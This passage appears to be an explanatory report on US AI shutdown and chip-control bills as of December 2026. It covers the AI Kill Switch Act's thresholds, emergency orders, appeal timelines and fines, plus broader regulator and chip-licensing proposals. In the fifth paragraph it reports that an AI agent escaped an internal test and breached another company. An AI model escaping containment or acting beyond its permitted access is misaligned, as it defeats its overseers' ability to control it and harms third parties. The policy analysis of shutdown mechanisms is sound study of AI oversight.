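As of early December 2026, none of the main American proposals has become law, and none of the congressional bills described here would require an off-switch inside a chip.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the company offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* describes controls that would act on models and user accounts. The company would operate these controls itself, so a network fault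 couldn't cause a false halt.

A mistaken order could cause a false halt. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have to decide within five days. If the order stayed in force during that time, the halt could last most of a week.

The bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its AI services would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and have about $35 million left. The maximum fine would exceed a company's daily income only if it earned less than $7.3 billion a year. Openly defying the government would carry other risks, but the fine alone might not deter the largest companies.

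The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from an internal test and breached another company, Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have applied to that breach, because it excludes incidents in structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, but in late November it was still in committee.

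Three broader proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act, still a discussion draft, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

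The Chip Security Act does concern hardware, but only its location. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government up to a year to require a way of verifying that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. Inspections could meet that requirement. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left performance throttling to a later study. Congress was considering adding the act to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

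The proposal closest to Petrie's comes from Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed computer chips. He told Reuters of a plan to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A chip would have to pass the licence check before it could connect. If the check happened only then, a licensing fault would not stop chips that were already running, but any chip that restarted would have to wait until someone fixed the fault.
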